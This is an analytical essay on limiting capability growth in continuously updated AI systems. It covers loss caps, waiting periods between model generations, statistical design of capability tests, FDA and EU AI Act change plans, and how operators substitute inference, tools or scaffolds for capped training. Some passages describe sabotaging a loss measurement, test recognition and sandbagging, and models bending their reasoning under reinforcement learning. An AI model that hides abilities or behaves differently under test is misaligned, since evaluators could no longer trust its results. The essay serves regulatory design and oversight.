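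A developer could also deliberately raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. For example, the developer could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and always assign it a probability of 10%. Every real token would then have 90% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.70 would now measure about 0.81 and appear to be a weaker predictor than the model that began producing new mathematics. During use, the software could ignore the meaningless token and scale up the others, which would restore the original probabilities exactly.

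An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick, but there may be subtler ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects it to be easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. Reinforcement learning seems the more serious of the two problems, because developers can use it to get around a loss limit without cheating.

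Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki himself described one such danger in *An Alien Mind*. A model whose reasoning seems well aligned can learn to bend that reasoning to reach its goal if it trains long enough on very hard objectives. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's reply, that developers could spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train, and so be ready for a large jump once the limit rose.

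Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would show whether AI was taking over its own development, but they are harder to turn into a single limit.

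### Half speed at best

How much would a cap on loss slow progress if post-training continued? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He measured their base models' log-perplexity, corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens, and fitted a formula for their scores on Epoch AI's public index:

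index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models predicted text equally well but one came out a year later, the later model would score 6.9 points higher on average.

Ivanov then estimated how fast the best open-weight reasoning models were improving overall, with no restriction on loss, and got 13.3 points a year:

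6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

Progress at a fixed perplexity was thus about 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the most advanced models, a cap could at most halve the pace. Over three years, the frontier would gain about 21 points instead of 40. Ivanov points out that this slowdown might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

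The result did not depend much on the text used to measure perplexity. Ivanov used nine datasets of web pages, code and other material, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This partly answers a criticism by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that OpenAI's use of code could exaggerate recent progress because newer models train on more of it. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the computer he used.

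His main caveat is that developers would behave differently under a cap. The 19 models came from companies that were free to improve their pretraining. If post-training and longer reasoning became the only ways to improve models, companies would put more money and staff into them, and progress at a fixed loss could exceed 6.9 points a year. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from the switch to reasoning models. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher at nearly the same loss. The comparison is rough because those points are on Anthropic's index. Still, another discovery of that size would make the estimate far too low.

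The estimate could also be too low. Open-weight developers can train on answers from stronger closed models, so some of the 6.9 points may come from teacher models whose loss was below any likely cap. If the cap applied to the teachers too, this source of improvement would also slow. "At most half" is therefore a reasonable estimate for one group of models, but not a strict bound on a cap's effect.

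A cap on pretraining loss would do almost nothing to limit a deployed system. The help-desk assistant's pretraining loss was set when its original model was trained, and nightly fine-tuning doesn't change it. A regulator could measure the assistant's loss again after each update, but a more capable assistant might then appear less capable, because training on customer conversations can make a model better at its job and worse at predicting other text.

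### Two weeks between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to details quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models until the waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

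Amodei wants to separate the routine use of AI within companies, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their successors without human involvement. For now, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

A waiting period applies to the finished model however it was trained, so a company can't avoid the wait by switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a level of loss at which models become dangerous. But someone must decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities, so the rule still needs some measure of capability. Researchers can also keep working with older models during the wait.

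The effect depends on how often new generations appear. gw puts OpenAI's two main 2026 models five to six months apart. If a generation takes 150 days and all progress towards the next one stops during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 9%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 40% to 60%. The real delay would be shorter because some work would continue.

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, considers a two-week wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations separate today's models from a loss of control, and nothing happens during the waits, six waits would add only 84 days. Häggström also criticises Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. Amodei believes a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

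A waiting period may be more useful for a system like the help-desk assistant. Suppose the internet provider holds each new version for 14 days before it talks to customers. Staff would have time to test it while the nightly training continued. The assistant would also influence its own training more slowly. Now, what it learns one night affects the next day's conversations, which become the next night's training data, so this cycle can repeat 365 times a year. With the waiting period, the cycle could repeat only about 25 times a year, even with the same number of gradient steps.

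## Testing capability directly

Holding each new version of the help-desk assistant for 14 days helps only if the internet provider has a good test to run in that time. The main advantage of an outcome-based test is that it measures the capability the rule is about. If the assistant gets better at breaking into networks, a test of that skill can show the gain whether it came from gradient steps, a program in the notes file, a new search tool or a stronger model's worked solutions.

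Testing capability directly works only if testers run the whole system, including its prompts, scaffolds and tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied how to tell when a modified model counts as a new one, and they left out improvements to these parts because they don't alter the model itself. That suits their question, but a test of the model alone would miss gains like the 43-point difference between two scaffolds running the same GPT-5.

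A test needn't take much computing. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each, the test uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a third of one night's fine-tuning. People's time costs more, because someone has to write questions that the model hasn't trained on, set up the tools and mark any answers that a program can't.

The change also has to be made before anyone can test it. This is a small problem for the assistant's weights, because the old version can stay in service during testing, but a bigger one for memory. The notes file grows with every conversation, so an assistant that passed a test in the morning has changed slightly by lunchtime. The provider could hold new notes back until the next test, but until then the assistant would not remember today's customers.

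### Choosing the skills

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to compare a model with its modified version. One is to give each version a score for several broad abilities and add up the differences:

distance = sum over abilities of |new score − old score|

They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because changes in the same direction add up. If one ability rises by a point a month and another by two, the sum is 3 points after one month and 36 after a year.

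As a limit on capability, the sum has two weaknesses. It counts losses as well as gains, so forgetting some chemistry looks the same as learning to break into networks. It also describes only broad abilities, so Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it wouldn't flag a model that had improved at just a few specific tasks. They suggest comparing individual answers if narrow changes matter, though the result then depends heavily on the questions. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would do better to score that skill separately and limit only the gains.

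Direct tests only measure skills that someone thought to test, while a cap on gradient steps at least applies equally to the others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The study rated written commitments, so actual practice may be better.

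The questions must also be the right difficulty. As Ho and colleagues explain, a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good one from an excellent one if both score 100%. An assistant could go from hopeless to nearly competent at a set of hard break-in tasks while scoring zero every month. Easier tasks that cover parts of the same skill would give earlier warning.

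The combined scale that Ho and colleagues built from around 40 benchmarks avoids this problem. In simulated data, it could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. That could help a regulator who wants to limit the pace of the whole industry, but the scale relies on results from many models, and the internet provider has only one assistant to measure.

### Effort and test recognition

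A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. The papers *s1* and *LIMO* report scores about ten points apart for the same unmodified Qwen model. An operator who wants to stay under a limit has a reason not to try very hard to bring out a system's abilities.

A rule can partly deal with this by fixing the testers' effort: how many attempts the system gets at each question, which tools it can use, and how much fine-tuning the testers may do. But methods for eliciting ability keep improving. If the testers write better prompts in June than in May, the score will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. They would need to rerun May's assistant with June's prompts to find out how much of the increase came from changes in the assistant.

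Test recognition is a harder problem. In 2026 system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), recent models more often showed signs of recognising a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users. It might also fail on purpose to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the reasons managing AI risk is unlike managing risk in older industries. Recognising a test isn't evidence of sandbagging, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

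The provider could make its tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real customer conversations. This would work well for ordinary help-desk skills but badly for dangerous ones, which customers rarely ask about. Counting gradient steps has an advantage over testing because the count is the same whether or not the model recognises a test.

### One point a month

Suppose the assistant answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

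- one score: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.6 percentage points
- difference between two independent scores: √2 × 1.6 = 2.2 points
- 95% margin for the difference: 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.4 points

If the assistant hasn't changed, two runs on separately chosen questions will differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time, so a regulator might ignore any smaller monthly gain. An assistant that gains one point a month would be 12 points better after a year, but its chance of exceeding that threshold in any one month is only about 6.5%, compared with 2.5% for an assistant that hasn't changed.

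Comparing each new version with the first one, instead of with last month's, solves much of this problem. The expected gain passes 4.4 points in the fifth month. By the eighth month, a single test has about a 95% chance of detecting it.

Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because the testers can then ignore all the questions on which the result stayed the same. Suppose that after a month the assistant gets 35 questions right that it used to get wrong, and 25 wrong that it used to get right. It has gained 10 questions, or one point, and the standard error depends only on the 60 that changed:

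√(60 − 10²/1,000) = 7.7 questions, or 0.77 points

The margin falls from 4.4 points to 1.5. A one-point gain is still too small to detect in one month, but pairing the questions and keeping a fixed starting point work well together. The last row of the table assumes that 80 results have changed after two months.

| Comparison | 95% margin | When a gain of one point a month should exceed it |
|---|---|---|
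| With last month, separate questions | 4.4 points | Never |
| With last month, same questions | 1.5 points | Never |
| With the first version, separate questions | 4.4 points | Fifth month |
| With the first version, same questions | 1.7 points | Second month |

To detect a one-point gain in a single month, the provider would need a much larger test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate the number of questions from the size of the gain and the acceptable risks of false positives and false negatives. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the standard calculation gives about 39,000 questions per version if each version answers different questions, or 4,700 if both answer the same ones and 6% of the results change.

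Pairing helps less when a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the assistant had a 50% chance of getting each question right, two runs would disagree on half the questions even if the assistant hadn't changed, and the margin would go back to 4.4 points. Asking each question ten times and averaging the results would cut this margin to 1.4 points. The 2025 paper *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives similar figures for a 164-question test, where pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points and averaging reduces it to between 1 and 2.

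Real tests are often less precise than their operators think. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true margin on separate questions would be between 7 and 11 points. One cause of such errors is counting different wordings of the same question as independent. A test with 200 questions in five wordings each may be little more precise than a test with 200 questions in one wording each, which would have a margin of 9.8 points. As a safeguard, the paper also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed, a simple check that any regulator could copy.

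Testing many skills creates false alarms. A provider that tests 20 skills 12 times a year could expect six apparent gains from chance alone, even if its assistant never changed. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

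### When a gate lets nothing through

A rule that forbids only statistically significant gains gives the operator a reason to run imprecise tests. Cutting a test from 1,000 questions to 100 raises the margin of error from 4.4 points to almost 14, so larger gains can pass. A stricter rule would require the operator to show that the gain is below some limit, such as 3 points. The 1,000-question test would then fail even if the measured gain were zero, and the operator would have a reason to run a more precise one.

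A strict rule combined with a weak test can stop all updates, including harmless ones. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) studies this problem in update gates, which admit a proposed update only if it passes a test. The gates required every update to improve a new skill without reducing success on older ones by more than 5 points. A capability limit would instead reject updates that improved a skill too much, but the statistics are similar.

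Ma and Wu compared two ways of calculating the margin. The first assumes only that each paired result lies between −1 and 1. Even if the old and new versions performed identically on every trial, this method would need 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison to rule out a 5-point loss. The second counts how often the two versions disagree, and needs only 117 pairs if they never disagree. If the true disagreement rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 117 pairs would be 0.95¹¹⁷, or about 0.25%. Ma and Wu set the permitted chance of error this low because they divide the total permitted risk among several comparisons and all future updates.

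They then simulated an agent that learned to push objects, with ten tasks arriving one after another. These are the results with at most 2,000 trials for checking each update:

| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success | Success lost on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Adopt everything, training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Adopt everything, with old examples mixed in | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
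| Gate using only the range of results | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate counting disagreements | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The range-based gate admitted no updates, so it admitted no harmful ones, and the agent learned nothing. Because counting only harmful updates would make this gate look perfectly safe, Ma and Wu also measure missed opportunities, the share of rounds in which at least one acceptable update was available and the gate adopted none. This share was 100% for the range-based gate and 60.4% for the better one.

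Mixing old examples into the training, with no gate, gave the best result. That shows how much a good training method can matter, but this was a toy simulation in which a separate adjustment for each task made forgetting easy to avoid. Updates to a language model would probably cause more disagreements between versions, so the better gate would need more trials. The finding about the useless gate should carry over more easily, since any gate with too little evidence must either admit updates it can't check or admit none.

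Ma and Wu also found a weakness in relying only on a fixed starting point. Suppose success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The final version is only 4 points below the first, so a gate that allows a 5-point loss would pass it, although the agent has lost 64 points since its best. They solve this by raising the reference whenever a test proves that a new version is at least as good as the old reference. Raising the reference would be a mistake for a limit on gains, because each approved gain would raise the starting point for the next. A gate that limits both gains and losses should therefore keep a fixed reference for gains and a rising one for losses.

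Another problem with repeated testing is that if the provider uses the same 1,000 questions every month, the developers will gradually learn which changes raise or lower the score, even if they never train on the questions. Ma and Wu require fresh trials for each decision. The provider can do this and still pair its results by keeping a copy of the first assistant, including its notes and scaffold, and running both that copy and the current assistant on each month's new questions. This doubles the computing cost, which is a small part of the cost of testing.

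### Medical devices that change by plan

Some regulators already approve changes before they happen. Since December 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to release certain changes without a new application if they follow a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI, including those that update themselves automatically. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three-part plan:

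1. A description of each planned change. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and they must stay within the device's intended use.
2. A protocol for making and checking each change, which covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

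In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart and blood-pressure signals and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a preset margin of the original device's. If it meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

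In a second version of the example, the retrained software can also predict an emergency before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it wasn't in the plan, so the FDA would require a new application. This is close to what a limit on capability growth needs, since an unplanned ability leads to a new review even though the retraining followed an approved method. But the example depends on the manufacturer noticing the ability and wanting to advertise it.

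The FDA's approach is mainly a performance test. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from its developers, and compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will stop their developers from learning too much about reused test data.

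The plan also restricts inputs, but there is no standard cap on their quantity. It specifies where new data will come from, which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining. The amount of new data may be a trigger, so collecting more can start an update instead of blocking one. The manufacturer must also follow the plan's protocol. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned improvement to ventilator software but has to use a different standard for judging correct answers than the protocol specified, so it needs a new application. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting boundaries on their range, which could include a cap on gradient steps.

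The FDA's procedure works well for a device with a narrow job, such as the intensive care software, where the rates of false alarms and missed emergencies cover most of what matters. But a language model can do thousands of things, and no plan could set a pass mark for each. The internet provider could use the procedure to test whether its assistant answers customers correctly and whether it has a few dangerous skills, but the assistant's other abilities would remain untested.

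### The AI Act's planned changes

The EU's exemption for high-risk systems that keep learning is much less detailed. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, the provider must determine the changes at the first conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also assess the changes then.

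The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required documents, which include a detailed description of the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. They also include the testing methods, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports that cover the planned changes. Annex IV doesn't limit the number of gradient steps or the size of the gain, and it doesn't require a comparison with the original version.

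| | FDA change plan | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What the company describes in advance | A few specific changes and how it will make each one | Changes to the system and its performance |
| Limits on training inputs | Approved data sources and methods, but no standard cap on quantity | Whatever the provider writes into its plan |
| Performance tests | Preset pass marks, with comparisons against the original and latest versions | Measures and tests that the provider documents |
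| Changes outside the plan | Usually need a new application if significant | Need a new assessment if they affect compliance or the intended purpose |

This leaves providers a lot of freedom because, as CERRE points out, they can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broader one can cover more later changes. Its example is an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that official guidance could include performance thresholds and lists of changes that do and don't count.

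There is still time to settle this. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*. These products include medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the AI Act and medical device law apply to devices that keep learning.

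A well-tested update to one AI system can still cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to alert nurses. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. But its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alert system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. To catch this, the hospital would have to test all three systems together after each update.

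## Why capping one quantity moves growth to another

The parts of an AI system also affect one another when a regulator limits only one of them. If the internet provider can't train its help-desk assistant as much as it would like, it can let the assistant reason for longer, give it better tools or improve its notes. The argument that single caps therefore disappoint has four steps:

1. A system's capability depends on several inputs, including training, memory, tools and the computation spent on each answer.
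2. These inputs can partly replace one another.
3. An operator who reaches a cap on one input will use more of whichever uncapped input is cheapest.
4. A cap on one input therefore slows growth by less than its past correlation with capability suggests.

A rule of thumb from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, shows how large the difference could be. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

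effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer planned to increase both pretraining and inference computation tenfold, for a total of 1.7. If a cap freezes pretraining and the developer changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.7, a cut of 59%. If the developer instead increases inference a hundredfold, the total is 1.4, a cut of only 18%.

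Ord warns against relying too much on the formula, because the benefit of extra inference depends on the task and eventually runs out. How much a cap achieves depends on how much of another input is needed to replace the capped one, and on the point at which substitution stops working.

### Trading training for longer answers

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute could replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that point, capability usually levelled off, except in mathematics and programming, where a developer can generate many answers and check which ones work.

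*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version of the essay, uses the same study to give a rate at smaller scales. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on public test results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

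| Estimate | Increase in inference | Increase in training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, mathematics and programming | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord, from the same study | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |

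Ruiloba Portilla describes the last row as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, but a factor of 14 is about 1.2. The actual increase in computation is probably smaller still, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the weaker models were about a third the size of the stronger ones, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens took only about 4.5 times as much computation (14.4 / 3.2).

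Inference can't replace training indefinitely, however. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at the same number of tokens. This weakens Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. But the number of tokens models could use before their scores levelled off generally grew over time. The data are also limited, and they exclude the method of generating many answers and keeping the best, for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the longest range.

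The amount of extra reasoning needed to make up for less training also differs between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra reasoning. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Longer reasoning might therefore work well for a help desk that uses a small model.

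Processing ten times as many tokens would also take little compute. The assistant's current 2 million tokens a day take about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ten times as many would take 3.2 × 10¹⁷, or 17 minutes on one A100 chip at full speed, and perhaps a few hours at the speeds chips reach when they generate text. At the low end of Ord's range, this would improve the assistant as much as tripling its pretraining compute, which would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ extra FLOP, equal to 15 million nights of fine-tuning. That estimate comes from other models and may not hold for this one. Even if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, a cap on nightly training would still leave a much larger source of improvement uncapped.

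### Gains outside the model

Tools and scaffolds don't have a natural unit like FLOP. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted their benefits into one. If a model trained with C FLOP reaches a score with some improvement that would otherwise require C′ FLOP, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Its compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore more than 20. Some of the other estimates were:

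| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a memory | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
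| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and were not highly confident in any single one. A technique that improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would doesn't make the model as useful overall as that extra training would. Most of these techniques are now standard, so the table records what developers found in a few years rather than gains still to come.

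Later results confirm that such gains can be large, but are mixed on whether the gains shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software faults, depending on the scaffold. For the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code reached 76.8%. This fits a hypothesis in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that a few basic tools raise the success rate steeply and further work on the scaffold adds little.

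*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested models on questions that require research and tools, found contrary evidence. The most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, where the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

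A scaffold can also give a weaker model some of a stronger model's ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Every scaffold improved the model's accuracy substantially, and some helped more than replacing it with the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. Under a cap on training, the internet provider could have a frontier model rewrite the assistant's scaffold, and the number of training steps would stay at zero.

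Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call all of these "non-model gains" and divide them into gains from more inference, the surrounding system, and special assets such as secret data or laboratory equipment. One of their examples is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Another is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

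One objection is that the model still limits how far a scaffold can take it, since most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can use one to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. They also say that most systems built on these models, including customer service agents, don't meaningfully advance the frontier. That is a good reason to keep any rule for such agents light.

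Existing thresholds do not account for these gains. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their compute thresholds creates a duty tied to inference. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models does require developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. Both can be right, because that duty applies to models the law already treats as posing systemic risk, and the threshold that usually puts them in that category counts only training compute.

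### Whether operators would switch

Operators may not substitute one input for another even when they can. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer, so Pistillo and Villalobos think that using longer reasoning to avoid a threshold might not be worth the money. But the cost of reasoning is falling quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues in reply to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one combined index falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. At those rates, a tenfold increase in cost would be offset in six to eight months. Some of the fall comes from better models, which a cap might keep off the market, so operators under a cap would probably wait longer.

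Cost matters even less to someone who needs only a few answers. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses 100,000 times as much inference costs $100. A criminal looking for a single security flaw could afford that, but a help desk that has to answer many questions could not.

US export controls on chips led to a well-documented case of a company designing a product to fit under a numerical limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

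By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links slower than the original's 900 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly making up for the restricted link speed with software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

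The United States revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a test of processing power per square millimetre to catch smaller chips. The revised rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 but had more and faster memory than the H100. Memory size and speed matter more for generating text than for training, so a limit on processing had moved the design towards inference. In April 2025, the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well.

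Nvidia broke no rule with the A800. It reduced the figure that was easiest to reduce. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, expects AI developers to do the same with FLOP thresholds. Nvidia took a few weeks to bring the changed chip design to market, and the regulator took a year to respond.

A cap can still slow progress. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models would lose about half their pace at a fixed perplexity. Training and inference also partly depend on each other. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. A cap strict enough to prevent that training would therefore limit what an operator could gain from inference.

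### One budget for everything

One remedy is to cap the inputs together. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting unusually heavy inference toward a model's training total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per prediction, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They convert the excess into two orders of magnitude of training, which brings the total to 10²⁶ and puts the model over the EU threshold. However, they mistakenly count the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude when it is four. By Ord's rule of thumb, four orders of magnitude of inference would equal 2.8 of training and the total would be about 6 × 10²⁶, so two reasonable conversions differ by a factor of six.

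The deeper problem, according to Ord, is that a joint threshold depends on how each customer uses the model, while a training threshold applies to the model itself. Under a joint threshold, the same model could move from under the limit to over it within a day as its use changes. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, or capability tests that allow heavy inference.

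For the help desk, a joint budget would need to cover memory as well:

a × training tokens + b × notes + c × inference tokens ≤ limit

The regulator would have to choose a, b and c. Training and inference can both be measured in FLOP, but nobody can choose a sensible b when a 400-byte program may help more than gigabytes of old conversations. A new search tool doesn't appear in the formula. The budget would also penalise larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from doing a larger task. A customer with a 300-page contract needs more tokens than one with a forgotten password, but the assistant is no more capable when it handles the contract.

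The exchange rates between inputs matter much less if exceeding a limit only triggers a test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a similar approach for training thresholds. If each input has its own trigger, an operator who switches from one input to another sets off a different trigger, and the regulator doesn't have to combine the inputs into a single total.

### A two-stage rule for the help desk

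Suppose the regulator has approved the assistant's routine: 50 gradient steps and 2 million tokens a night, with a fixed training recipe. The limits below are illustrative. In the first stage, the provider must test the assistant as soon as any of these happens:

1. **Extra training.** Training beyond the approved routine adds up to 250 steps or 10 million tokens since the last test.
2. **Notes.** The assistant has written 150,000 tokens of notes since the last test, including text that replaced older notes. It normally writes about 120,000 in 30 days.
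3. **Inference.** The average number of tokens per request, including hidden reasoning and calls to other models, doubles from its level at the last test, or any one request uses more than a million.
4. **Changes of kind.** The provider changes the training recipe, the source of the training text, the underlying model, the tools or the scaffold, or the assistant saves a program in its notes.
5. **Time.** Thirty days have passed since the last test, whatever the counts.

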